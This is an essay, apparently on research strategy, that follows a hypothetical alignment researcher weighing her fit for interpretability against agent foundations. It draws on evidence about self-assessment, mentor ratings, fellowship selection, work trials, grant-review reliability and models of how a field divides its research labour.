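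A model that doesn't flatter her can still be a poor judge of research ideas. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tell which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks. Models not specially trained for the task did little better than guessing. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search the literature. On 45 pairs of ideas about language models, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five specialists. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, it reached 77%.

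This shows that specialists can be bad at predicting results even in their own area, and that a model can do better after learning from thousands of known results. Nobody has a list of past alignment agendas and their effects on the safety of advanced AI. Citations can serve as a substitute, and *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained to recognise influential research from them. But if Ruth asked such a model about interpretability, she would mostly learn how much attention the work was likely to attract.

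Other teams have compared models with expert opinion. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The three best model judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59, so they agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Some models favoured proposals written by a model from their own family, which is another reason for Ruth to have people write the descriptions.

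Models have done worse on safety research. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher had a clear and confident preference. Other researchers agreed with that preference 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model, Claude Fable 5. Most of the other models were close to chance. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points. One commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that the models couldn't search the web, so both researchers and models might do better with more resources. Anthropic has released a newer version of Fable since then.

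Even a model that matched researchers perfectly on this test wouldn't give Ruth an outside view, because it would have learned to reproduce the field's preferences and any biases in them. Ten copies would share those biases, so they couldn't replace ten independent judges. Ruth can count a model as one extra judge at most, and only after giving it the descriptions in several orders. If it ranks interpretability first when that description is at the top and fourth when it's at the bottom, she should leave out the model's vote.

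## Comparing self-assessed fit with mentor feedback, work trials and funding decisions

Ruth has now used several methods to test her claim that interpretability matters, but whether she should work on it also depends on her personal fit. She scored her fit as 5 for interpretability and 2 for agent foundations, which made her work worth 30 and 20 respectively, but nobody has checked those scores. If her real fit for interpretability is 3, her work there is worth only 18, less than the 20 for agent foundations, and she is on the wrong agenda even if she judged the importance of both correctly.

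Mentors, employers and funders can help Ruth check because they have seen many more researchers than she has. Their feedback is evidence about the fit claim but says very little about the importance claim. Funders are a partial exception because they judge agendas as well as people, so a grant may mean that they like Ruth, interpretability or both.

She also needs separate evidence about each agenda, because comparative advantage depends on both. Her interpretability mentor can correct the 5 but probably not the 2.

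### How well people know their own abilities

Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their own abilities with test scores, grades or supervisors' evaluations. The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both measures follow a bell curve, the person with the higher self-rating in a random pair will be the better performer about 59% of the time.

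People judged some of their own abilities much more accurately than others. The correlation between self-assessment and performance was 0.63 for language competence, where learners find out at once whether anyone understands them, and 0.09 for nonverbal skills such as detecting lies, where people rarely find out whether they were right. It was 0.32 for simple tasks and 0.20 for complex ones. Alignment research is complex and gives slow feedback, so the correlation for alignment researchers is probably nearer the bottom of this range.

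Self-ratings of a specific skill were also more accurate (0.28) than general ones (0.18). Ruth should therefore ask whether she can find the fault in a failed training run within a day, rather than whether she is a good interpretability researcher. Doing a task doesn't seem to help much by itself, since people who rated themselves afterwards were hardly more accurate than those who rated themselves beforehand.

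A low correlation means that self-ratings rank people poorly, not that people overrate themselves. It can arise just as easily when some people are too modest. The NeurIPS authors expected far more acceptances than they got, but a particular researcher may still underrate their own ability.

Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed that people judge their own less visible traits, such as anxiety, better than others do, but that others are better judges of traits people badly want to have, such as intelligence. In an account for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that when people rated themselves and those close to them on such desirable traits, the self-ratings had almost no relationship to reality. Ratings by close others were often more flattering, but they put people in a realistic order.

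The judge has to know the person well. Vazire noted in a discussion published by the National Humanities Center (2010) that strangers and even friends find it hard to judge someone's intelligence. This research concerned personality rather than research ability, but it suggests that Ruth is the best judge of whether she dreads another month of debugging, while someone who has worked beside her for a year is probably a better judge of whether her ideas are good.

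### What a mentor's praise is worth

Some of the best data on mentors in AI safety come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs about 120 new researchers with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Mentors rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. According to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in these ratings. This is a halo effect, in which a mentor who thinks well of a fellow rates everything about them highly. If Ruth's mentor praises her research execution, she can't assume the mentor judged it separately from how pleasant she is to work with.

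The ratings are also generous. MATS (2026) reports in an analysis of its selection process that the average in each of four cohorts was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. A fellow who hears "seven out of ten" may feel encouraged without realising that it is slightly below average. Zell and Krizan point out that people tend to take praise as evidence of their ability even when the person giving it is just trying to be liked.

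Mentors judge fit for their own agenda. In the analysis of how mentors' teams ranked applicants for summer 2026, interpretability teams gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight teams gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. The same applicant could therefore look outstanding to the first group and ordinary to the second. Mentors also have projects to finish, so they may be slow to tell a useful student that they would do better on another agenda.

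Ruth can get more from a mentor by asking questions that politeness can't answer:

- Of the last ten people you supervised, how many did better work than I did?
- Which of them am I most like, and what are they doing now?
- What did I take longer to learn than they did?
- If you had one place next year, would you give it to me or to a typical applicant?
- If your agenda lost its funding tomorrow, what would you tell me to work on?

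The ranking question is probably the most useful, because a mentor who gives everybody an 8 still can't put everybody in the top three. Close observers in Vazire's research were also good at ranking people, even though they rated all of them too kindly. Jonas could collect the answers for her, since mentors may be franker with him.

She should ask the same questions of someone in agent foundations who has seen her attempt that kind of work. If nobody has seen her attempt it, her fit score of 2 is a guess.

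### What a fellowship's decision shows

Getting into a fellowship is a more public signal than a mentor's opinion, and a harder one to obtain. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures for summer 2026:

| | All applicants | Empirical track | Theory track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 1,683 | 687 |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 638 | 229 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's team | 189 | 147 | 75 |
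| Offered a place | 126 | 107 | 36 |

Only 5.7% of applicants got an offer. But two thirds of the rest never reached a mentor, because a language model had graded them too low against a fixed scoring guide. On the empirical track, mathematics counted for only 7% of the total score. The guide also reduced the score for research skills by 40% if the applicant's experience was in a distant field. A gifted mathematician could therefore be rejected from that track without any researcher considering what they might achieve.

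The theory figures show how a shortage of places can look like a lack of talent. Mentors ranked 11% of the applicants who had chosen theory and 9% of those who had chosen empirical work. Yet about half of the ranked theory applicants received offers, compared with almost three quarters of the ranked empirical applicants. Some applicants are counted in both groups because they could choose several tracks, but theory seems to have had fewer places for people whom mentors wanted. An applicant on the waiting list should ask whether a shortage of places was the reason they didn't get an offer.

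Applications don't predict later work very well either. In three earlier cohorts, what MATS knew about fellows when they applied explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in their mentors' later ratings.

MATS says that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security and that 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. That doesn't prove the programme picked the right people, because it may have trained them well or just helped them get jobs. In a MATS survey of 123 alumni, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. The survey was voluntary and successful alumni were more likely to answer, but the replies suggest that researchers who count up their successes may count some of the same evidence twice. If a fellowship leads to a reference and the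 reference leads to a grant, the grant is only partly new evidence of fit.

### What a work trial predicts

Employers often prefer to watch people work. In 1998 an influential review rated work samples, in which candidates do part of the job, as the best of the common ways to predict job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set out the much lower estimates they had reached the year before:

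| Method | Correlation with job performance, 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The old figures were too high because of a statistical correction. If an employer hires only people with high test scores, the scores of its employees vary less than those of its applicants, which makes the test look less useful than it is. Statisticians call this *range restriction* and adjust for it. But about 80% of the studies had tested people who already had the job, most of whom had been hired on some other basis, so there was little restriction to adjust for. Earlier reviewers applied the full correction to these studies anyway. Critics think Sackett and colleagues correct too little, at least for tests of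 general mental ability.

At a correlation of 0.33, the better of two work samples comes from the better worker about 61% of the time. That correlation is only slightly higher than the average of 0.26 that Zell and Krizan found for self-assessments of vocational skills, although the two figures use different corrections. A trial is still useful because its errors are unlikely to be the same as Ruth's. Sackett and colleagues examined every combination of five other common methods and found an average correlation of 0.47, higher than for any single method in the table.

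Applicants to MATS may face coding tests, work tests, interviews and reference checks, depending on the mentor. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* reports that one mentor, Neel Nanda, relied heavily on a work task and held no interviews. In 2026, 393 applicants also took a test of research taste. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors' teams ranked applicants who exceeded expectations on it about four times as often as those who fell below them. This shows that the test results agree with mentors' choices, but not yet that they predict good research.

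The timed coding test did less well. In three cohorts it predicted who got in but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings, and the MATS analysis recommends giving it less weight. That recommendation may be too harsh, because range restriction applies fully here. Mentors rated only accepted applicants, and those accepted despite a poor coding score must have had other strengths, which would raise their ratings and hide any advantage the good coders had. Still, the result shows that a fellow with a top coding score has no reason to expect a better rating than other fellows.

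### Why short trials suit some agendas better than others

Most trials last between a few hours and a few weeks, which is enough time for someone to write code, run an experiment and interpret it. Theoretical work rarely fits in that time. Suppose one theorist produces a useful result every four months on average, another produces one a year, and the results arrive at random times. In a two-week trial, the better theorist has an 11% chance of producing a result and the other has a 4% chance. If both took such a trial, there is an 86% chance that neither would produce one.

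If two experimentalists differ by the same factor of three, averaging nine and three experiments every two weeks, the better one will finish more in a given two weeks about 95% of the time. An employer who waited a full year would see the better of the two theorists ahead only a little over three quarters of the time.

If Ruth tries both agendas for two weeks each, she will probably finish something in interpretability and nothing in agent foundations. She may conclude that theory doesn't suit her, although most theorists would also have finished nothing in that time. She can learn about her fit from whether she hates working without feedback, but not from having finished nothing.

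A two-week trial of theory work should measure something a person can do in that time. Lena could give Ruth a published argument with a known gap and see whether she finds it, or ask her to turn a vague question into three precise ones. Other theorists can then grade her work alongside their own students' work, without knowing who wrote what. This is a weaker test than a year of research, but it produces a result within the trial.

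Experience also distorts trials. Sackett and colleagues note that work samples don't suit jobs where people learn the skills after they start. Ruth has trained in interpretability for years, so a trial of other work would compare a skill she has practised with one she hasn't. She should compare her improvement between the first week and the last with that of other beginners.

### How consistently reviewers decide

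A different set of reviewers would often have made a different grant or conference decision, so these decisions are weaker evidence of ability than researchers take them to be. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 scientists review 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found no agreement about the applications' quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the application's content.

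This famous result exaggerates the problem. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) point out that the NIH had already funded all 25 applications, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with each other. This range restriction lowers agreement, just as it lowers a test's correlation with job performance. In two sets of applications that included the bad ones, they estimated reliability at more than 0.6, where 1 is perfect.

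A single reviewer is much less reliable. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites reliability figures between 0.17 and 0.37 from funders in several countries. At those levels, each application would need between 6 and 15 reviewers to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. In the paper's own study of almost 135,000 reviews at four Norwegian funders, reviewers' lasting habits accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement. So if a researcher was rejected because of bad luck with reviewers, the cause was more likely how those reviewers reacted to that proposal than how they usually review.

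Reviewers agree more often about weak applications than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether poor applications deserved funding 81 to 82% of the time, but agreed on the best-scoring applications only 33 to 35% of the time. Ruth can therefore learn more from a rejection with very low scores than from a near miss.

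Machine-learning conferences show the same pattern. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a NeurIPS experiment in which two committees reviewed the same 882 papers. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. Random decisions would have made that figure about 77%, so the reviews did contain information. When one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it 14.9% of the time. A smaller experiment in 2014 gave similar results.

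Being more selective would have made the decisions more arbitrary. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers that its committees recommended for special presentations, one committee would have accepted 29 papers and the other 25, with just 3 in common. Unanimity within a committee did little to prevent arbitrary decisions either. For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

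Discussion can produce that kind of unanimity. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) presents experiments in which agreement within panels rose from 0.08 to 0.67 after reviewers talked, while agreement between panels ended slightly below zero. So if five reviewers turn down Ruth's proposal after discussing it together, their verdicts are closer to one independent opinion than to five.

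These reviewers were judging biomedical grants and machine-learning papers. Alignment proposals may be no easier to judge, since the safety researchers who scored proposals for *TASTE* agreed with one another barely more often than chance. How much Ruth can learn from an alignment funder's decision depends on how the funder made it, so she should ask how many people scored her application, whether they scored it before discussing it, how close it came to being funded, and whether the funder ran out of money. Most importantly, she should ask whether the doubts were about her or about interpretability, because only doubts about her bear on her fit.

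### Adding up the results

Suppose Ruth thinks there's an even chance that she is a good fit for interpretability. A funder accepts 30% of good-fit applicants and 10% of poor-fit ones. After a rejection, the chance that she is a good fit is

0.5 × 0.7 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 44%.

An acceptance would have raised her estimate to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. That is a change of 25 percentage points, compared with 6 for a rejection, because most applicants of both kinds get rejected.

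| Result | Chance that Ruth is a good fit |
|---|---|
| No applications yet | 50% |
| One rejection | 44% |
| Three rejections by funders who always decide alike | 44% |
| Three rejections by funders who decide alike half the time | 39% |
| Three independent rejections | 32% |
| One acceptance | 75% |
| One acceptance and three independent rejections | 59% |

Rejections are independent here if, among people with the same fit, being rejected by one funder doesn't make rejection by another more likely. Rejections from three funders who all prefer quick experiments, or who ask the same adviser, aren't independent. If the funders' tastes are identical, Ruth learns nothing more from the second and third rejections. In the fourth row, the funders share a single judgment in half of cases and decide independently in the rest.

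How much a decision reveals about fit also depends on the acceptance rate. If a fellowship accepts 9% of good-fit applicants and 3% of poor-fit ones, which would make it about as selective as MATS, a rejection lowers a 50% chance of good fit only to 48%. Where most applicants succeed, a rejection is stronger evidence than an acceptance. About 80% of the MATS fellows who apply for an extension get one, based on their mentor's evaluation and a review of their proposed research. If MATS extended 95% of good-fit fellows and 65% of poor-fit ones, an extension would raise a 50% chance of good fit only to 59%, but a refusal would lower it to about 13%. The rates for good and poor fits are invented, but a fellow who gives more weight to being admitted than to being refused an extension might have it backwards.

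Ruth can add her mentor's ranking in the same way. Suppose mentors place half of good-fit researchers and a fifth of poor-fit ones in the top third of their past students. If Ruth is in the top third, that multiplies her odds of being a good fit by 2.5. Together with one rejection, this brings her probability of being a good fit to 66%. But if her mentor also wrote the reference for a successful grant application, adding the grant as a separate signal would count the mentor's opinion twice. In the MATS selection data, references from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than any other kind of reference, so this overlap is probably common.

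### Explaining the results away

Researchers can make any of these results fit what they already believe. If a funder's panel rejects Ruth's application, she can say that it doesn't understand interpretability, but if it accepts, she can say that experts recognised good work. She would then be treating the panel as competent only when it agreed with her.

This also breaks the rule she followed for her cruxes, that her belief today must equal the weighted average of her possible later beliefs. If an acceptance would raise her estimate from 50% to 75%, a rejection has to lower it slightly, to 44%.

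Some excuses are easy to check. If the funder doesn't understand interpretability, it should have turned down other interpretability proposals in the same round, and its published grants will often show whether it did. If Ruth blames a rushed application, she can ask a colleague whether the final version was worse than her usual work. As she did with her cruxes, she should write down what each outcome would mean before the email arrives.

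A large grant can mislead her in a less obvious way, by making her more confident that interpretability matters when the funder may have been impressed mainly by her coding. She would then be using evidence that she is good at the work to rationalize a belief that the work is important. Unless the funder explains why it rates the agenda highly, she should not change her importance scores.

Less confident researchers instead discount acceptances, deciding that the programme was desperate or the mentor was being kind. The acceptance rate is a good check on this, since a programme that turns away 94% of its applicants isn't desperate.

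They may also give up because of results that are mostly noise. The funder in the example would reject 70% of good-fit applicants on their first attempt. If everyone quit after three independent rejections, the field would lose 73% of its poor-fit applicants and 34% of its good-fit ones. Beygelzimer and colleagues advise authors not to be too discouraged when a conference rejects their work. At MATS, returning applicants do better than first-timers, mainly because more of them get past the early stages. Some have probably improved, but more determined or promising applicants may also be more likely to reapply.

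Ruth shouldn't keep applying forever, either. By the tenth independent rejection, the chance that she is a good fit would be less than 8%. Before she starts, she can decide how many months and how much money she is willing to spend, and which results would make her stop. She should also apply to funders with different tastes. If she sends one funder both an interpretability proposal and an agent foundations proposal, she can compare the comments on her ability in each. Two poor reviews of her interpretability work and an encouraging one of her theory would be a good reason to spend a few months on a longer trial with Lena's group, though they wouldn't prove that she should switch.

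## Whether a field benefits from researchers who overrate their own agendas

A field may benefit from researchers who overrate their own agendas. If everyone judged the agendas accurately, they might all join the same one, while researchers who each believe too strongly in their own may explore more possibilities. Ruth has spent weeks checking whether she overrates interpretability, because she assumes that overrating it would do harm. If it would instead help the field, she could skip the checks and return to her research.

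### Why everyone shouldn't join the best agenda

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist a better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only guesswork would have revealed the structure, so they still haven't found it.

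Kitcher also gives real examples, such as continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move continents, but a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks science was better off because they persisted, even if the evidence at the time made their choice look irrational.

Take a field of ten researchers and two agendas. Agenda A has a 50% chance of success with five people and 55% with ten. Agenda B has a 30% chance with five. If all ten work on A, the field has a 55% chance of success. If five work on each, and the agendas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

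1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 65%.

The agendas may not be independent, since advanced AI could arrive before either is ready. If B could succeed only when A did, the even split would give the field a 50% chance of success, which is worse than putting everyone on A. The split is better if B has more than a 10% chance of succeeding when A fails.

According to Kitcher, dividing researchers between agendas makes most sense when a field has plenty of people, a few people can make progress quickly, and the agendas are about equally promising. If either agenda would need all ten researchers to make any progress, they should all work on the better one.

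### Spreading out without false beliefs

If each of the ten joins the agenda most likely to succeed, they all end up on A. Now suppose five of them wrongly think B has a 60% chance and join it instead. Their mistake raises the field's chance of success from 55% to 65%.

But people with accurate beliefs can produce a similar split. Kitcher compares the high-minded chemists with a community whose members judge the odds correctly but mainly want to win a prize. If everyone on a successful agenda is equally likely to win it, each of ten people on A has a 5.5% chance, while each of five people on B has a 6% chance. Some people will therefore choose the less promising agenda to improve their own chance of winning. In Kitcher's simplest case, they divide roughly in proportion to the two agendas' chances of success, which would put about six of the ten on A.

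Science's *priority rule*, which gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, is a real incentive of this kind. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) explains the rule as a way of distributing researchers among programmes that most benefits society.

Prize-seekers can still get stuck on A, because nobody wants to be the first to leave if one person alone on B would have only a 2% chance of success. Kitcher's solution is to have laboratory directors move a whole group at once. A funder could do the same by paying five people to start on B.

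Researchers who care more about the result than the prize can also work out which agenda to join. On A, the last five people raise the field's chance of success by 5 percentage points, but on B they would raise it by 15. Each of them can correctly believe that A is the better agenda and still choose B. Kitcher calls scientists willing to do this "altruistically rational".

He doubts that people who want only to find the truth for themselves would work on a theory that is probably false, because doing so tends to produce more false beliefs. A LessWrong post, *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, disagrees, arguing that truth-seekers would suspend judgement and explore both theories when the evidence is almost even, and that a neglected idea would attract them because they could learn things from it that nobody else was learning. If so, a field can cover several agendas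 without anyone overrating their own.

### Stubborn researchers and early consensus

Researchers who start on different agendas may all abandon one of them too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this with scientists choosing between two methods. In each round, every scientist applies the method they currently rate higher 1,000 times. They then update their estimates using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. In one version, the methods succeed 50% and 49.9% of the time, so if each were tried for one round, the worse method would do better about 48% of the time.

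If everyone sees every result, a run of bad luck can turn the whole group against the better method. Nobody uses it after that, so no new results can correct the mistake. Groups whose members each heard from only two colleagues found the better method more often than groups whose members all heard from each other.

Stubbornness can also protect a group by keeping some scientists testing a method after disappointing results. Suppose two scientists both expect a method to succeed half the time, but one gives that belief the weight of 4 earlier trials and the other gives it the weight of 4,000. The method then succeeds in 480 of 1,000 trials. The first scientist's estimate falls to 48.0% and the second's to 49.6%. If both rate a rival method at 49%, the first switches to it and the second keeps testing the original. In Zollman's simulations, when scientists held their starting beliefs very strongly,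 groups that shared all their results did best.

His historical example is stomach ulcers. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. The study used a stain that doesn't show the bacterium well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea decades later and received a Nobel Prize in 2005.

*Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2026) presents a similar model, in which moderate confirmation bias helps a group because its members learn more slowly and so explore for longer.

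Neither model shows that people should overrate an agenda because it is theirs. The groups benefit because their members change their minds slowly, which Ruth could do while estimating interpretability's importance accurately. They also have to change their minds eventually. When Zollman's scientists were very stubborn and also heard from few colleagues, many groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success, but he couldn't get his results published, so his persistence did little for other researchers.

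Alignment researchers are in a worse position than the scientists in Zollman's models, who get clear results every round. Nobody can yet count how often interpretability makes a far more capable system safe, so a stubborn researcher might never see the evidence that should change their mind. Zollman's *Networks* (2025), a survey of research on how networks affect beliefs, calls the relationship "quite complex" and draws only a few general lessons. Zollman's models are a reason not to abandon an agenda after one bad result, but Ruth can't use them to decide how stubborn to be.

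### What doubt costs

Another argument for leaving researchers alone is that belief in their work motivates them. Magnus (2014) suggests in *Science and Rationality for One and All* that scientists who stay agnostic about their approach might not pursue it vigorously enough. He quotes the philosopher David Christensen, who accepts that some inquiry may work best when investigators are irrationally confident in their pet hypotheses, but denies that this makes their confidence rational.

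It is plausible that a field benefits from researchers who overrate their own agendas, especially where results are rare. A theorist who produces a useful result every four months on average has a 47% chance of going three months without one. If theorists reconsidered their agenda after every quarter without a result, good ones would often quit because of bad luck.

Checks also take time. Suppose Ruth spends two weeks on them, about 4% of her working year, and there's a 10% chance that they lead her to work worth 50% more. The expected gain is 5% of a year's work every year, so she makes up the lost time within a year. If the checks also shake her confidence enough to reduce that year's output by a tenth, she needs almost three years to make up the loss. And if she spent two weeks on them every month, she'd have only half her time left for research. These figures are invented, but they suggest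 that occasional checks are worth the time and constant self-examination isn't.

Magnus partly defends confident researchers, arguing that people who would rather risk a false belief than miss a true one can reasonably believe a theory on weaker evidence than a cautious colleague would require. But he doesn't allow them to believe a theory because they would like it to be true. That would be wishful thinking, so his defence doesn't cover rationalization.

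### Biases that gather people on one agenda

In the example with ten researchers, the false belief added 10 percentage points because it moved five people to the neglected agenda. Now suppose that all ten trained on A, because A had the jobs and the mentors, and that each overrates what they know. None of them volunteers for B, so the field stays at 55% when accurate beliefs could have taken it to 65%.

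This second case may be closer to alignment research. AE Studio's respondents already favoured interpretability and evaluations, and MATS offered far more places for empirical work than for theory. If people come to overrate whatever they are trained in, most of them will overrate agendas that are already popular. Individual biases may therefore not balance out, though this doesn't prove that the popular agendas have too many people.

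The prize system can fail in the same way. Strevens's later paper *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) examines how one programme can end up with far more researchers than it should. Competition for credit may limit the crowding, but it can't fully undo a bias that draws too many people to a programme.

Slow learning also does less good if researchers never leave their agendas. Someone who mainly loves type theory, a branch of logic, might apply it to alignment and keep doing so long after the evidence favours something else. They may also simplify a problem until it is interesting but no longer useful. Someone who aims directly at making AI safe has more reason to notice this and switch. But people get attached to their work, so a researcher can start out aiming to make AI safe and end up working mainly out of love for the subject. This argument is based on incentives, and nobody seems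 to have measured how often either kind of researcher changes direction.

### Working on an agenda and advising others about it

Even if a field needs people to work on B, it doesn't need them to tell everyone else that B has a 60% chance of success. Suppose funding cuts leave enough money for only five researchers. The funder should keep A, which has a 50% chance. If the funder relies on a reviewer who works on B and believes the inflated figure, it will keep B instead, and the field's chance will be 30%. The reviewer's advice would then lower the field's chance by 20 percentage points, more than the 10 points their research helped add.

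Students can be misled even when no one is rationalizing. Suppose an agenda has a 30% chance of success, and 100 people estimate that chance independently. Their estimates follow a bell curve centered on 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If only people with estimates above 40% join, about 16 will, and their average estimate will be 45%. A student who asks only those 16 will hear an overestimate. Cryptocurrency companies attract staff in a similar way, since hardly anyone would join one without expecting prices to rise.

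Small biases can also add up in ways that reviewers don't notice. A consultant who had analysed the cost-effectiveness of a startup's medical device reread the published article about ten years later and saw that almost every choice slightly favoured the device. The consultant had felt objective at the time, and peer reviewers had missed the bias because each estimate was reasonable by itself. If an estimate of an agenda's value multiplies ten factors and each is 7% too high, the result is almost twice what it should be.

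Effective altruists face this problem when they evaluate their own organisations. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, questioned people whose career changes 80,000 Hours had counted among its most valuable in a 2018 review. Some of them gave the organisation much less credit than it had claimed. Inflated evaluations like this can mislead the donors and job applicants who rely on them.

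Some people would defend biased advice too. *rationalism and social rationalism*, another LessWrong post, argues that people should be somewhat "pigheaded" in what they advocate, because behaviour that makes an individual less accurate can help society get things right. This can work in a debate, where the audience knows that each speaker is defending a side and hears the others. But Jonas, who is still choosing an agenda, may ask only Ruth for advice. If she wants to argue for one side, she should tell him so and send him to Lena for the other.

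### Keeping the agenda and dropping the claim

Ruth can have most of the benefits without overrating her agenda. Based on her own scores, she can already say, "Agent foundations probably matters more, and I should keep doing interpretability." The field keeps a productive interpretability researcher, and Jonas gets honest advice.

It's less clear that people can keep this up. Magnus suspects that a scientist's declared agnosticism may be fake. If someone equips a laboratory for one approach, hires people who share it and never has to act on any other assumption, they behave exactly as a believer would. Most of the American prostate specialists favoured the treatment they delivered, but the British urologists who preferred radiotherapy show that some people can practise one approach while rating another more highly. People often argue hard for claims they would refuse to bet on, which also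 suggests that effort doesn't always depend on belief.

Ruth can keep the distinction more easily by acting differently in each role. In her own project, she can assume that interpretability will work and pursue the idea as far as it goes. When she reviews grants, she can compare interpretability proposals with each other, which she is better placed to do, and leave comparisons with agent foundations to reviewers who work on neither. When she talks to newcomers, she can start from her written importance scores and mention the agenda's failures. Magnus cites a similar rule from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought scientists could rationally stay with a struggling research programme but must not "deny its poor public record".

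Her advice over the next year, like her old emails, can show whether she has really dropped the claim.
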